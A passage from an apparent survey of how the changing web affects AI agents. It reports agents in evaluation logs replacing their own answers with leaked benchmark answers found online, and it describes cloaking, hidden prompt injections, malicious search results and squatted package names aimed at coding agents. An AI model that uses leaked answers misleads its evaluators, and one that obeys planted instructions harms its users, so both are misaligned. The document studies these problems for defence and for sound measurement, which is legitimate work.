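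AIR's next study looked at content that was already malicious. *Every Major Search API Fed AI Coding Agents Malicious Content, Benchmark Finds* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company sent 4,719 programming queries to eight search services that agents use, and that 534 searches returned known malicious content. If every query went to every service, that is about 1.4% of nearly 38,000 searches. Rates for individual services ranged from 0.8% to 2.2%.

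The study counts several kinds of attack, including fake software packages, so it does not estimate how often expired domains cause harm. AIR based its queries on the coding sessions with the most searches, which may not be typical, and it has not released the queries or its scanner. It also measured what the search services returned, not what agents then did. In one clearly hostile example, a page designed to rank first in searches about cryptocurrency projects was linked to a code repository that distributed malware. The download link no longer worked, so the researchers recovered the malware from a web archive.

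An agent can also reach a malicious domain without searching, because language models sometimes invent web addresses. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, asked two small models for the addresses of 913 well-known brands. The models produced 2.1 million different URLs, of which 37% didn't resolve and 0.6% were known to be malicious. Attackers registered some of the invented domains 18 to 51 days after the researchers had predicted them. Ordinary web filters are unlikely to block such new domains because they have no bad reputation yet.

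Unit 42 says about 250,000 of the invented domains were still unregistered. That number is hard to reconcile with Unit 42's own breakdown, in which only about 88,000 of the URLs had an unregistered main domain. The prompts were designed to provoke invented addresses, so ordinary users would probably see fewer.

### Files written for AI agents

Some websites publish a file called llms.txt, which summarises the site for language models and links to its most important pages. Software companies also use such files to tell coding agents how to install their products. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, describes a study of these files by an Israeli start-up. Its researchers scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms, and found 8,265 files. Of these, 120, each on a different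 site, pointed to a domain or a code package that nobody had registered. (A code package is ready-made software that programmers download by name from a public registry.)

The researchers registered a handful of the free names and uploaded packages that contacted their server when a machine ran them. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company had contacted the server, and a few dozen more responses followed. The packages also recorded which programs had started the installation, including Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. It is unclear how many of the installations involved an agent. Still, this is stronger evidence than AIR's 36 domains, because machines inside real companies ran a stranger's code.

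The company wrote the installation command in good faith, but it became dangerous when somebody else registered the name in it, so nobody had to plant a malicious instruction. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* points out that a name may be unregistered for many reasons. A typing error or an abandoned package would be enough. URL-list datasets have the same weakness, but the consequences can be worse here because an agent may run what it downloads.

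Most llms.txt files probably have few readers. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) cites a survey in which 97% of them received no requests. Coding agents that look up software documentation may read them more often. Common Crawl itself analyzed 584,107 files and found that 2.5% belonged to domains advertised for sale.

A summary can also be outdated when the site it describes is current. The llms.txt file at proform.com lists Common Crawl's crawler as blocked, but the site's access rules allow it. webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026) found that 110 hosting-industry domains published an llms.txt file, and reported that none had a control that would detect a change to it. "None" may be too strong, because a company's internal monitoring is hard to see in an outside audit.

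### Pages that depend on the visitor

Cloaking, in which a server shows different pages to different visitors, makes it harder to check what an agent has read. Servers can recognise AI agents fairly easily because many use the same browser-automation software, run in data centres or openly identify themselves. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) explains how an attacker could use these signs, known as a fingerprint, to send agents a page with malicious instructions while everyone else gets the normal one.

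A person who opens the same address to check the agent's work would then see nothing wrong. An earlier crawl can also miss the attack, because the server may recognise the crawler and send it the harmless page, or the site's owner may have added the malicious version after the crawl.

Zychlinski tested the attack on an internal website with software documentation. When the server recognised an agent, it required a secret key from the user's computer before showing the documentation. The attack worked on the coding tool Cursor with each of three models, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This shows that the attack can work, but the paper doesn't report the number of trials, and all three models date from 2025.

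Criminals already use cloaking on domains that appear in instructions for agents. Programmers often put a made-up domain in example code without checking who owns it. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the security company Manifold Security found that some of these domains led to cloaked scam pages. Those domains appeared in 359,000 files on the code-hosting site GitHub and in 349 agent skills, which are sets of instructions that an agent loads for a particular task. These are counts of mentions, not victims.

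Sites sometimes serve different content to different visitors without hostile intent. A survey of llms.txt files at 100 companies (ai.rud.is, 2026) used a download program that identified itself as an ordinary browser, because some servers send different content to command-line tools. Automated comparisons of the versions served to different visitors will therefore raise false alarms.

Comparing the pages served to agents and to browsers is still one of the better defences. In its second study, AIR fetched each page twice, once as an agent and once as a browser. This exposes a server that changes its content according to how visitors identify themselves, but it may miss one that checks network addresses if both requests come from the same data centre. Zychlinski also suggests splitting an agent into two models, where one with few permissions reads the web page and passes only structured data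 to the one that makes decisions.

### Instructions hidden in web pages

The malicious text in a cloaked page is usually a prompt injection, which is text written to make a model follow the author's instructions instead of the user's. Prompt injection also works without cloaking, because a web page can contain text that software reads but people don't notice. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* lists common ways to hide the text, such as shrinking it to a single pixel, making it almost transparent or putting it in comments in the page's code.

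To see how common these instructions are, Google searched several of Common Crawl's monthly archives for typical phrases such as "if you are an AI". Most matches were false alarms, because researchers and bloggers quote such phrases when writing about the subject. Google then used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each suspicious passage, and people reviewed the results.

Many of the remaining instructions were pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away or requests to recommend a business. A smaller number were meant to steal data or delete the user's files. The number of malicious instructions grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google found little sophistication in these attempts, and many looked like experiments by individual site owners.

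The 32% rise is hard to interpret because Google published no absolute numbers. It could have been a rise from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. Each archive is also a different sample of the web, and the comparison covers only three months. The search would have missed unusual wording, most social media, and any page whose server recognised Common Crawl's crawler and sent it a clean version.

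Common Crawl found only four serious prompt injections in its collection of 584,107 llms.txt files, all apparently written by technical people to make a point. In one, the author tells the model that it is now a dog and should bark.

Other companies have found injections with a clearer criminal purpose. The security company Forcepoint found one that contained a complete PayPal payment with step-by-step instructions for an agent, according to Help Net Security. Zscaler, another security company, identified a payment scam and a campaign imitating a cryptocurrency platform, both of which combined hidden instructions with attempts to rank higher in search results. An assistant that can only summarise such pages might give a misleading answer, but one that can make payments could lose the user's money.

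### An invented hot-dog contest

A single article on a personal website can mislead a search-based system, without hidden text, an old domain or any technical skill. In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article for his own site that ranked the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He based the ranking on a championship that doesn't exist and put himself first. According to his account, quoted in *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026), ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI summaries in Google Search were repeating the claim within 24 hours, though Claude was not. The chatbots sometimes noted that the article might be a joke. After Germain added that it was "not satire", they seemed to take it more seriously for a while.

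The chatbots almost certainly found the article through search, not in their training data as Schneier's title suggests, because a new page can't get into a trained model within a day. It probably worked so well because no other page answered the question. A false claim about a well-covered subject would have to compete with thousands of existing pages.

Corrections can spread just as quickly. When a reader asked the chatbot Grok the question on the day of Schneier's post, it answered that the article was deliberately fake and summarized the news coverage. But most false pages will never get that much attention.

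### Open search or a private corpus

A company can avoid some of these problems by having its system search a private corpus, a collection of documents that the company selects, copies and updates itself. None of the studies above directly compared this approach with searching the web, so the comparison below is inferred from how each attack works.

| Problem | Open web search | Maintained private corpus |
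|---|---|---|
| Outdated advice | May find new guidance quickly, but old pages can still rank higher | Keeps old advice until someone replaces it, but can record when each document stopped applying |
| Expired domains | The new owner's page can appear in results | The stored copy is unaffected until the next automatic update |
| Unregistered names in instructions | An agent may install whatever a stranger uploads | The same, if the agent can still download from the internet |
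| Cloaking | A reviewer may see a different page from the agent | A reviewer can read the same stored text as the model |
| Hidden instructions | Any page in the results may contain them | Fewer sources, but an instruction that gets in stays until someone removes it |
| New false pages | Can appear in answers within a day | Stay out unless someone adds them |

The private corpus is safer from false pages and new domain owners, because strangers can't add to it by publishing a page. It loses much of that advantage if the company fills it by automatic crawling or includes material that outsiders can write, such as customer emails.

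Storing documents doesn't help when the danger is in something they refer to. If a company saved a copy of a supplier's installation guide, an agent following it would still download the package from whoever owned the package name at the time. To prevent this, the company would have to store the packages too, or restrict what the agent can install.

How well a retrieval system handles outdated advice depends on how well the company maintains its corpus. In the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, large models handled old documents almost perfectly if the prompt said when the advice had stopped applying. A maintainer can add that information to every document, but few web pages include it. Somebody also has to notice each change, and software can't always do this alone. When the researchers used a program to save the official pages behind their 87 medical questions, 48 of the pages blocked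 it or were unavailable.

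## Agent benchmarks that run on live websites

When a web page changes, a live-web benchmark can give an agent the wrong score. The evaluator may not notice, because a failure caused by the website often looks just like one caused by the agent.

### A film search and how to score it

*WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) presents Mind2Web-Live, a benchmark of 542 tasks on live websites. Its scoring uses "key nodes", the steps an agent has to take however it completes the task. For example, one task is "Find top-rated upcoming adventure movies on Rotten Tomatoes". An agent can start from the site's front page or a search engine, and can pick the genre before or after sorting the list, but it must open the page of upcoming films, filter for adventure and sort by popularity.

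A program checks whether the agent has reached each key node. Where possible, it checks the address of the page the agent is on, because a redesign is less likely to change a page's address than its buttons. The agent gets a point for each key node it reaches and completes the task only if it reaches all of them. A task has 4.5 key nodes on average.

The agent can fail without making a mistake:

- The site closes or drops its list of coming films, so nobody can do the task.
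- A redesign changes the addresses, so an agent that finds the right films misses the expected key nodes.
- The right answer changes. The film task would survive this, because its key nodes don't name any films, but a task with a stored list of titles would not.
- The site takes the agent for an unwanted bot and shows it an error page or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to tell people from programs).
- The page depends on the visitor's location or login. ESPN, for instance, may show or hide ice hockey on its front page depending on the country, according to Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*.

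Other benchmarks have a language model judge the agent's screenshots. WebVoyager (2024), a widely used set of 643 tasks on 15 sites, works this way. A model judge handles redesigned pages better but also makes mistakes. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark Online-Mind2Web, whose judge agreed with human annotators about 85% of the time. WebVoyager's judge agreed with them less often.

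### How quickly tasks expire

Mind2Web is a 2023 collection of 2,350 tasks on 137 websites. Nearly half of the tasks became outdated within two years, according to *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026). Mind2Web-Live and Online-Mind2Web both reuse some Mind2Web tasks.

Xue and colleagues checked 650 randomly chosen Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were either impossible or had an outdated reference solution. An outdated solution is a recorded series of clicks that no longer works, though a person might still complete the task by another route. The share of tasks that nobody could do was therefore probably below 47%, but Xue and colleagues don't report it separately.

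Pan and colleagues found a much lower rate in 2024, about a year after Mind2Web's release, when 96 of the 780 tasks they examined (12%) had expired. If tasks kept expiring at that rate, 23% would have expired after two years, about half of what Xue and colleagues counted. The wider definition probably explains much of the gap. Pan and colleagues also left out every task that mentioned a specific date or time, and those expire fastest. They later had to repair 18 tasks in three months. If those came from the full set of 542, that is about 3% a quarter, which is consistent with 12% a year.

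WebVoyager has become outdated at a similar rate. More than 75 of its tasks contain fixed dates, such as a hotel stay in Bali from 1 to 4 January 2024. By late 2025, *Fara-7B* (2025), which presents a small web agent, had to remove about 48 tasks as impossible and update the dates in another 50. These changes affected about 15% of the benchmark.

Some reference answers that seem to have expired were wrong from the start. *WebFovea* (2026) sorts 100 live-web tasks by outcome and finds 13 whose reference answer didn't match the site. In some, the site had updated its data, but in others the answer used a different definition, such as global warming potential over 20 years instead of 100.

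### Repairing a test changes it

Tasks whose fixed dates have passed are the easiest to repair, but changing the dates can also change the difficulty. One team added eight months to every date. On a site where the agent has to click through a calendar month by month, a stay eight months away takes more clicks than one next week. Akkil and colleagues replaced the fixed dates with a formula, so a stay in Bali, for example, always starts 20 days after the test. Many evaluators who changed dates did not explain how.

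Removing tasks gives evaluators more room to improve their own results. The makers of the agent Browser Use dropped 55 WebVoyager tasks as impossible for a 2024 test, while two other companies dropped 8 and 3. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also removed tasks for their agents but didn't say how many. Akkil and colleagues judged many of the 55 to be difficult but possible. Browser Use reported 89% on the remaining 588 tasks, or about 523 successes. Its score on all 643 tasks could have been between 81% and 90%, depending on how it would have done on the 55 that were dropped.

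The makers of another agent, Skyvern, rewrote tasks to make them easier. In a task to find a chocolate chip cookie recipe, for example, they lowered the required rating from five stars to 4.5.

Xue and colleagues promise to replace any outdated Online-Mind2Web task with one of similar difficulty, measured by the number of steps a person needs. This should keep the average difficulty roughly stable, though two ten-step tasks on different sites can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. A simpler way to keep results comparable is to reuse a task set that others have already repaired, as *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) does with the WebVoyager set from *Fara-7B*.

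Akkil and colleagues also tested OpenAI's Operator, an agent from early 2025, and found that it solved 68.6% of their revised tasks, compared with the 87% that OpenAI had reported on WebVoyager. The revised set replaces easy questions with harder ones and requires the agent to use the named website, so the gap between the two scores doesn't measure how much OpenAI's figure was inflated.

### When the site blocks the agent

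Blocking is an unusual source of error because it depends on who runs the test. In *WebFovea*, 16 of the 100 tasks were on sites that the researchers could not reach from their network, though a team elsewhere might have been able to open them.

Small technical choices, such as how a program identifies itself, can determine whether a website blocks an agent. In *RMSWeb* (2026), the test program normally identified itself as an ordinary desktop Chrome browser. This triggered the Cambridge Dictionary site's anti-bot defences, so the researchers ran that site's 43 tasks separately, without the Chrome identification. Those tasks made up 7% of the 588 in the test. If the site had blocked them all, an agent that would otherwise have solved 60% of them would have scored more than four percentage points lower overall.

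Evaluators disagree about whether a blocked agent has failed. At least two teams in 2024 counted CAPTCHAs as failures, and most others didn't explain what they did. One argument for counting them is that a blocked agent hasn't done what the user wanted, whatever the reason. But the score then partly depends on the site's defences and the tester's network, not just the model. Akkil and colleagues let a person solve the CAPTCHA if the task depends on that site. They allow a second attempt after an outside failure such as an outage, but not after the agent's own mistake, such as clicking the wrong button.

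Xue and colleagues excluded sites with strong bot protection when they built Online-Mind2Web. Its scores are therefore less affected by bot blocking, but they apply only to sites that allow agents.

### What broken tasks do to a score

Suppose an agent solves 60% of valid tasks and 15% of the tasks in a benchmark are broken. If it fails all the broken ones, it scores $0.85 \times 0.60 = 0.51$, or 51%. More generally, if $b$ is the share of broken tasks, $s$ the success rate on valid tasks and $f$ the share of broken tasks that the judge wrongly or luckily marks as solved, the score is

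$$S = (1 - b)\,s + b f$$

Suppose model A is tested in March, when every task works, and model B in September, when 15% are broken. If both solve 60% of the working tasks, A scores 60% and B scores 51%. On a benchmark the size of WebVoyager, that nine-point gap is more than three times its standard error, so A would appear significantly better in an ordinary significance test. B would have to solve about 71% of the working tasks to match A's score.

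Errors of this size can reorder a leaderboard. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists ten results on Online-Mind2Web, ranging from 32.3% to 42.3%. If the leading agent had been tested after 15% of the tasks had broken, its score would have fallen from 42.3% to 36.0% and its rank from first to ninth.

An evaluator who knows $b$ and $f$ can solve the formula for $s$. But this assumes that the broken tasks were no easier or harder than the rest. It is safer to discard every task that was broken in either run and compare the two models on what is left. That requires records that many evaluators don't publish:

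- the date and place of each run
- the result for every task, including retries and blocks
- the status of every task at that time, and how somebody checked it
- the exact wording of the tasks and the version of the judge
- saved pages or screenshots with their times

Akkil and colleagues also want benchmark maintainers to formally remove dead tasks and then recalculate all earlier scores, which requires results for each task. *WebFovea* recommends storing a dated screenshot as evidence for each reference answer, and *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) calls for version numbers on tasks, environments and graders.

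An agent's screenshots show only the pages it opened, so they aren't enough to establish a task's status. If an agent never found the list of upcoming films, its screenshots can't show whether the list still existed. Pan and colleagues solved this by periodically replaying a recorded solution and having a person check what failed.

A single failed attempt doesn't prove that a task is broken. In *From Local Skills to Long-Horizon Web Tasks* (2026), an agent that attempted the same tasks three times solved 60% of them at least once but only 39% in an average run. The test covered six WebVoyager sites. The researchers excluded Apple and arXiv because both sites had changed substantially since their first experiments.

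Without such records, an evaluator can only run all the models again in the same period, as the researchers in *RMSWeb* did.

### The same task on a changed site

A redesign can make a task harder without breaking it. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) measures this using an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each built in six versions modelled on archived pages from different periods of the web. Some older versions have the search box at the bottom of the page or long articles without a table of contents, while the modern version of the shop has pop-up ads. The content and the 231 goals are the same in every version, which gives 1,386 tasks.

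The study tested open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Qwen-3 VL 8B solved 20% to 28% of the tasks, depending on the version, when it read the page's code, and 2.6% to 21.4% when it worked from screenshots with numbered labels on the page's elements. People solved about 97%.

Training on example solutions from only one version made agents more fragile. The table shows the success rates of Qwen-3 4B, which read a text outline of each page. Version 1 is the oldest design, version 5 resembles today's web and version 6 is a plain, minimal layout.

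| Training examples | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Version 1 only | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| Version 5 only | 13.6% | 18.8% | 15.5% | 16.8% | 20.1% | 17.8% |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

Training on version 1 barely raised the success rate on version 1 and halved it on version 5. Training on five versions raised it on every version tested, including version 6, which was not used in training. Part of that gain may come from having about five times as many training examples.

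These results mean that sorting tasks into working and broken isn't enough to correct a score. After a redesign, every task may still be possible, yet an agent trained on the old site could lose half its successes while another agent loses none. The effect on leading agents is probably smaller, because Ishmam and Marino tested small models, and the site versions they compared differ far more than a site's usually do over six months.

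*SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) tests agents that save procedures from earlier tasks, called skills, and reuse them. It has 355 tasks on self-hosted copies of GitLab (software development), Magento (online shops) and WordPress (web publishing). Each agent learns its skills on one version of the software, then attempts matching tasks on that version and on a different version or theme. The benchmark repeats both tests with a rearranged page structure, and again with pop-ups that block the page.

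They tested four ways of learning skills, using the models DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The average success rates of the four methods were as follows.

| | No added change | Rearranged page | Blocking pop-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version where the agent learned | 46.4% | 41.1% | 22.0% |
| Different version or theme | 35.5% | 29.4% | 15.4% |

Switching versions lowered success rates by about 11 points, and pop-ups cut them by more than half. Outdated skills probably did not cause most of these losses, because two of the four methods made only 0.16 and 0.09 skill calls per task and so used no saved skill in most tasks. Pop-ups probably hinder these agents whether or not they have learned skills beforehand. Chen and colleagues recovered some of the loss for one method by having the agent check which actions were possible on the current page before choosing one. With pop-ups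 on the original version, its success rate rose from 26.7% to 33.2%.

### Live sites, copies and generated sites

Researchers who prefer live sites argue that saved pages leave out too much of the web. Mind2Web's original test used saved pages, and Xue and colleagues object that such a collection is always incomplete, so the agent can only follow the route somebody recorded. In *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) ask agents to research a topic online and turn the results into slides, documents or spreadsheets. They reject a fixed set of saved pages because finding good sources among many poor ones is part of the task. They also reject the Internet Archive, which limits how fast agents can search and has broken copies of some niche sites.

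To limit the damage from changing pages, Gill and colleagues choose facts that appear on several sites and don't depend on the date. *CAP* (2026), another live-web benchmark, uses relative dates and accepts several possible answers, but still warns that its scores will drift. These precautions make the tests somewhat less realistic, because people often want information that changes, such as today's prices.

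The best-known alternative to live websites is WebArena, a self-hosted benchmark from 2023 with 812 tasks on four web applications. Every agent starts from the same state, and a program checks the outcome. GPT-4 solved 14% of the tasks at the time, and people solved 78%. Ishmam and Marino defend controlled sites, arguing that nobody can isolate the effect of a single change when everything on the live web can change at once.

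A copy of a website also lets the evaluator inspect the site's database. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) describes WebVoyager-Static, an offline version of all 643 WebVoyager tasks that uses this check to catch cases in which an agent appears to have succeeded but the cart is empty or the booking was never submitted. On a live shop, an evaluator can't see the database and would have to rely on screenshots.

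Critics reply that copies of websites are too clean. Yuan and colleagues point out that WebArena has no pop-ups, cookie notices or network delays. The pop-up results in *SkillShift-Bench* support this objection, since agents that do well on a clean copy can do much worse once something blocks the page. But copies may not have to be so clean, since Chen and colleagues added the pop-ups to a self-hosted site and could still repeat the test.

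WebForge, by Yuan and colleagues, uses four AI agents to create benchmark tasks and websites automatically. One agent plans a task, another builds a website for it, a third repairs faults and adds disturbances such as pop-ups and delays, and a fourth tries the recorded solution in a real browser. Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 passed. Each site is a set of static files, so evaluators can run the same test years later. The best of 14 model configurations, Gemini-3-Pro, solved 75.9% of the tasks overall and 58.0% of the hardest third.

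WebForge's final check confirms that a task can be solved in at most 50 steps, which many live-web benchmarks can't guarantee on a given day. It doesn't show that the site behaves like one people use. Xue and colleagues object more generally that machine-written tasks tend to be biased and similar to one another.

### Scoring answers that keep changing

*Mind2Web 2* (2025) keeps the live web but doesn't store the answers. In one of its 130 tasks, the agent has to find five pieces of furniture at IKEA within a budget. The right products depend on the day's catalogue, but the requirements don't. Each task therefore comes with a tree of criteria and its own judge program, which uses a language model to check the answer and the pages it cites. If $K$ is the set of critical criteria at some point in the tree and $N$ the set of others, the score there is

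$$s = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any criterion in } K \text{ scores below 1} \\ \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{u \in N} s(u) & \text{if all of } K \text{ score 1 and } N \text{ is not empty} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An agent that exceeds the budget gets zero. Otherwise, each suitable piece of furniture earns a fifth of the points. The scoring trees have 50 nodes on average and up to 603. Human reviewers found that 99% of the judges' verdicts were correct.

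This approach solves the problem of changing answers, but the tasks and judges took more than 1,000 hours of work, or about eight hours each. It doesn't help when a task's website has closed, or with blocking. If the judge opens a product page a week after the agent did, the price may have changed, so an evaluator should save the cited pages when the agent answers.

### Does skill on copies carry over?

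Evidence is mixed on whether scores on copies predict scores on live sites. In 2024, Pan and colleagues tested three models on 40 tasks, using both Mind2Web's saved pages and the live sites. On the saved pages, MindAct, a model trained on Mind2Web, chose the right next step 44% of the time, compared with 28% for GPT-4 and 16% for GPT-3.5. On the live sites, MindAct reached 26% of the key nodes, compared with 41% for GPT-4 and 35% for GPT-3.5.

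That reversal is weaker evidence than it seems. The test on saved pages penalised any step that differed from the recorded one, even if it would have worked, so the two tests measured different things. The live results also differed by only one task, as each GPT model completed four out of 40 and MindAct completed three.

In *Mage-VL-Cowork*, five models scored 12.8 to 33.1 points lower on WebVoyager-Static, which uses offline copies of websites, than their developers had reported on live sites. The offline test has stricter scoring, so the drop doesn't show how much harder the copies are. The drop also varies too much across models to predict an offline score by subtracting a fixed amount from the live one. A better comparison would run the same agents on a site and its copy on the same day, with the same scoring rule, and check whether the agents rank in the same order on both.

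Training on artificial websites seems to help agents on real ones. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on short exercises, such as setting a filter or dragging an item, from a collection of invented websites. With a planner that split longer tasks into such steps, the agent gained 20.0 points on WebVoyager and 16.1 on Online-Mind2Web without training on either, though some of that gain came from the planner. The result suggests that practice on artificial sites is useful, but an agent's score on those sites could still be a poor guide to how it ranks on live ones.

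## Search agents that find test answers online

Changes on the web can also raise an agent's score if someone publishes the test answers. Training contamination occurs when a model's training data included the test, so the model may remember the answers. Search-time contamination occurs when an agent finds test questions or answers on the web while taking the test.

Training contamination stops growing once training ends, but search-time contamination can keep growing because an unchanged model may be able to find more copies of the test every year. People copy popular benchmarks to other sites, print sample questions in papers and discuss the hard ones in forums. BrowseComp, a widely used search benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, has 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) reports that BrowseComp's questions and answers have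 spread through papers, leaderboards, logs and repeated evaluations.

Testing can also put benchmark questions into training data. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) audited 30,104 user messages that supply part of a commercial agent's training signal. Four contained benchmark questions that people had typed in during internal testing.

### Blocking one hosting site

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named the problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. They tested three Perplexity search agents on three benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), with 2,500 expert-level questions; SimpleQA, with 4,326 short factual questions; and GPQA, with graduate-level science questions. A program counted a question as contaminated if any web address the agent retrieved contained both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name. Hugging Face is a site where researchers share models and datasets.

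The agents retrieved such a page for about 3.4% of the HLE questions, 1% of the SimpleQA questions and 2% to 4% of the GPQA questions. HLE's official copy is open only to approved users, but the agents found copies that other people had uploaded without that restriction. In some logs, the agent replaced its own answer with the one in the dataset.

On HLE, the most thorough of the three agents scored over 20 points higher on contaminated questions than on the others. The contaminated questions may have been easier, so Han and colleagues ran them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, blocking the site would lower an agent's score on all of HLE by only about half a point. On GPQA, finding a copy did not clearly raise scores, and they hardly changed even without any search.

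The URL check misses copies on other sites. When the researchers allowed only pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell by more than expected from blocking Hugging Face, at least for the most thorough agent on HLE. Later copies and discussions may explain this, but newer pages can also contain legitimate information, and Perplexity's date filter was incomplete. The rates may not apply to other agents. Those from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link in 2025, possibly because their tools couldn't read its dataset previews.

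### Three levels of leakage in medical tests

A link to a dataset doesn't prove that the agent saw an answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, therefore distinguish three levels of leakage and detect each in a different way:

- In benchmark metadata leakage, the search results include an address that points to the benchmark or to a site with exam questions. A program compares each address with a list of patterns, such as dataset names and the flashcard site Quizlet.
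- In question-context leakage, the agent opens a page that has the question's wording or source passage but not the answer. A program finds the longest stretch of text that the page shares with the question and divides its length by the question's.
- In explicit answer leakage, the page has both the question and its correct answer. A language model decides this, and it must find a long word-for-word match with the answer beside it.

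The first level is very broad because its patterns include ordinary words such as "test" and "question". By this measure, about three quarters of the questions in one benchmark had some leakage. The third level is much more reliable. When people checked part of one benchmark, they found that the language model had caught 83% of the leaked answers with no false alarms. On another benchmark, 95% of its flags were correct.

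Wang and colleagues ran most of their tests on Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent whose searches and reasoning outsiders can read. The table shows how often the agent retrieved an answer on six medical benchmarks. HLE-149 consists of 149 biology and chemistry questions from HLE. The study divides questions with leaked answers into separate groups, which the second and third columns combine.

| Benchmark | Questions with answer retrieved | Accuracy on those questions | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy without web search |
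|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 34 of 1,273 (2.7%) | 97% | 91.3% | 89.0% |
| MedMCQA | 507 of 2,089 (24.3%) | 95% | 87.3% | 72.5% |
| MMLU, medical part | 42 of 544 (7.7%) | 98% | 94.9% | 92.0% |
| MedXpertQA | 23 of 2,450 (0.9%) | 74% | 40.6% | 28.5% |
| HLE-149 | 3 of 149 (2.0%) | 100% | 24.8% | 15.4% |
| Medbullets | 9 of 298 (3.0%) | 89% | 76.2% | 73.2% |

MedMCQA stands out because its questions come from Indian medical entrance exams, which exam-preparation sites and forums republish. Wang and colleagues say that accuracy exceeds 95% once the agent has the answer, however difficult the benchmark is. This is clearly false for MedXpertQA and roughly true for four of the six benchmarks, though in one of those four the agent had the answer to only three questions.

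The timing is good evidence that agents use the leaked answers they find. On MedQA, the agent's current answer was correct in 8% of cases just before it retrieved the leaked answer and in 90% just after. The 8% is artificially low because cases where the agent had not yet proposed an answer counted as wrong. After retrieving the leaked answer, some agents at first chose the wrong option because the website listed the options in a different order, but they corrected themselves a turn or two later.

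Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. But it scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so those pages probably added at most two percentage points. Google also doesn't show the agent's full search process, so a visit doesn't prove that the agent relied on the page.

Another commercial agent, Valyu, had no leaks on the same 100 questions, probably because it searches selected sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers. When the researchers gave it questions derived from PubMed articles, they found leakage in 65 of 100 according to their appendix, but 78% according to the main text. It is debatable whether all of this is contamination, since a doctor may want an agent to find the article behind a medical question.

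### From leaked answers to an inflated score

Let $c$ be the share of questions whose answers the agent retrieves, $a$ its accuracy on those questions and $r$ its accuracy on the rest. The observed score is

$$S = (1 - c)\,r + c\,a$$

If $r$ is 40%, $c$ is 3% and $a$ is 95%, the score is $0.97 \times 0.40 + 0.03 \times 0.95 = 0.4165$, or about 41.7%. The leaks add $c(a - r)$, or about 1.7 points. A difference that small can matter on a close leaderboard. Han and colleagues cite two OpenAI models that were 2.2 points apart on HLE.

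This calculation assumes that the agent would have solved the same share of the leaked questions as of the others. Wang and colleagues also assume this when they compare groups of questions, but some of their results suggest otherwise. On MedQA, the agent scored 88.0% on questions with benchmark metadata leakage and 92.8% on those without it. On MedMCQA, it scored only 62% when it found a question online without the answer. These scores are probably lower mainly because the agent searches longer when it is unsure, so it finds copies of the hardest questions most often.

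For MedMCQA, the estimated effect of the leaks depends heavily on how hard the leaked questions are assumed to be. If they were as hard as the others, the formula gives $r$ = 84.9%, and the leaks added about 2.4 points to the score. If the agent would otherwise have solved only 62% of the leaked questions, the leaks added about 8 points.

For HLE-149, the comparison probably overstates the effect. Wang and colleagues report inflation of up to 4%, which seems to be the gap between the full score of 24.8% and the 20.8% on questions without metadata leakage. But the agent retrieved the answers to only three questions, which could have added at most two points even if it would otherwise have got all three wrong. Chance or differences in question difficulty could explain the rest, since a score on 149 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

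Rerunning the affected questions with the leaks blocked avoids this problem. Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp results in the *Claude Opus 4.6 system card*, a public report on one of its 2026 models, after an improved check found 11 "unintended solutions" by a group of agents working together. With the leaks blocked, the agents still solved 8 of the 11, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. The *Claude Sonnet 4.6 system card* also reports 11 such cases for that model, which still solved 5 of them. Its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

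For the single-agent versions, Anthropic marked the newly flagged solutions as wrong. This probably overcorrects, because the reruns show that the models could solve many such questions without the leak. The corrections are small, but they include only leaks that the original check missed and the improved check caught.

### Confirming what the model already knows

A search benchmark can also give a misleading score even if the test has not leaked. A model that already knows enough to guess the answer may need the web only to confirm it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes three tests of how common this is.

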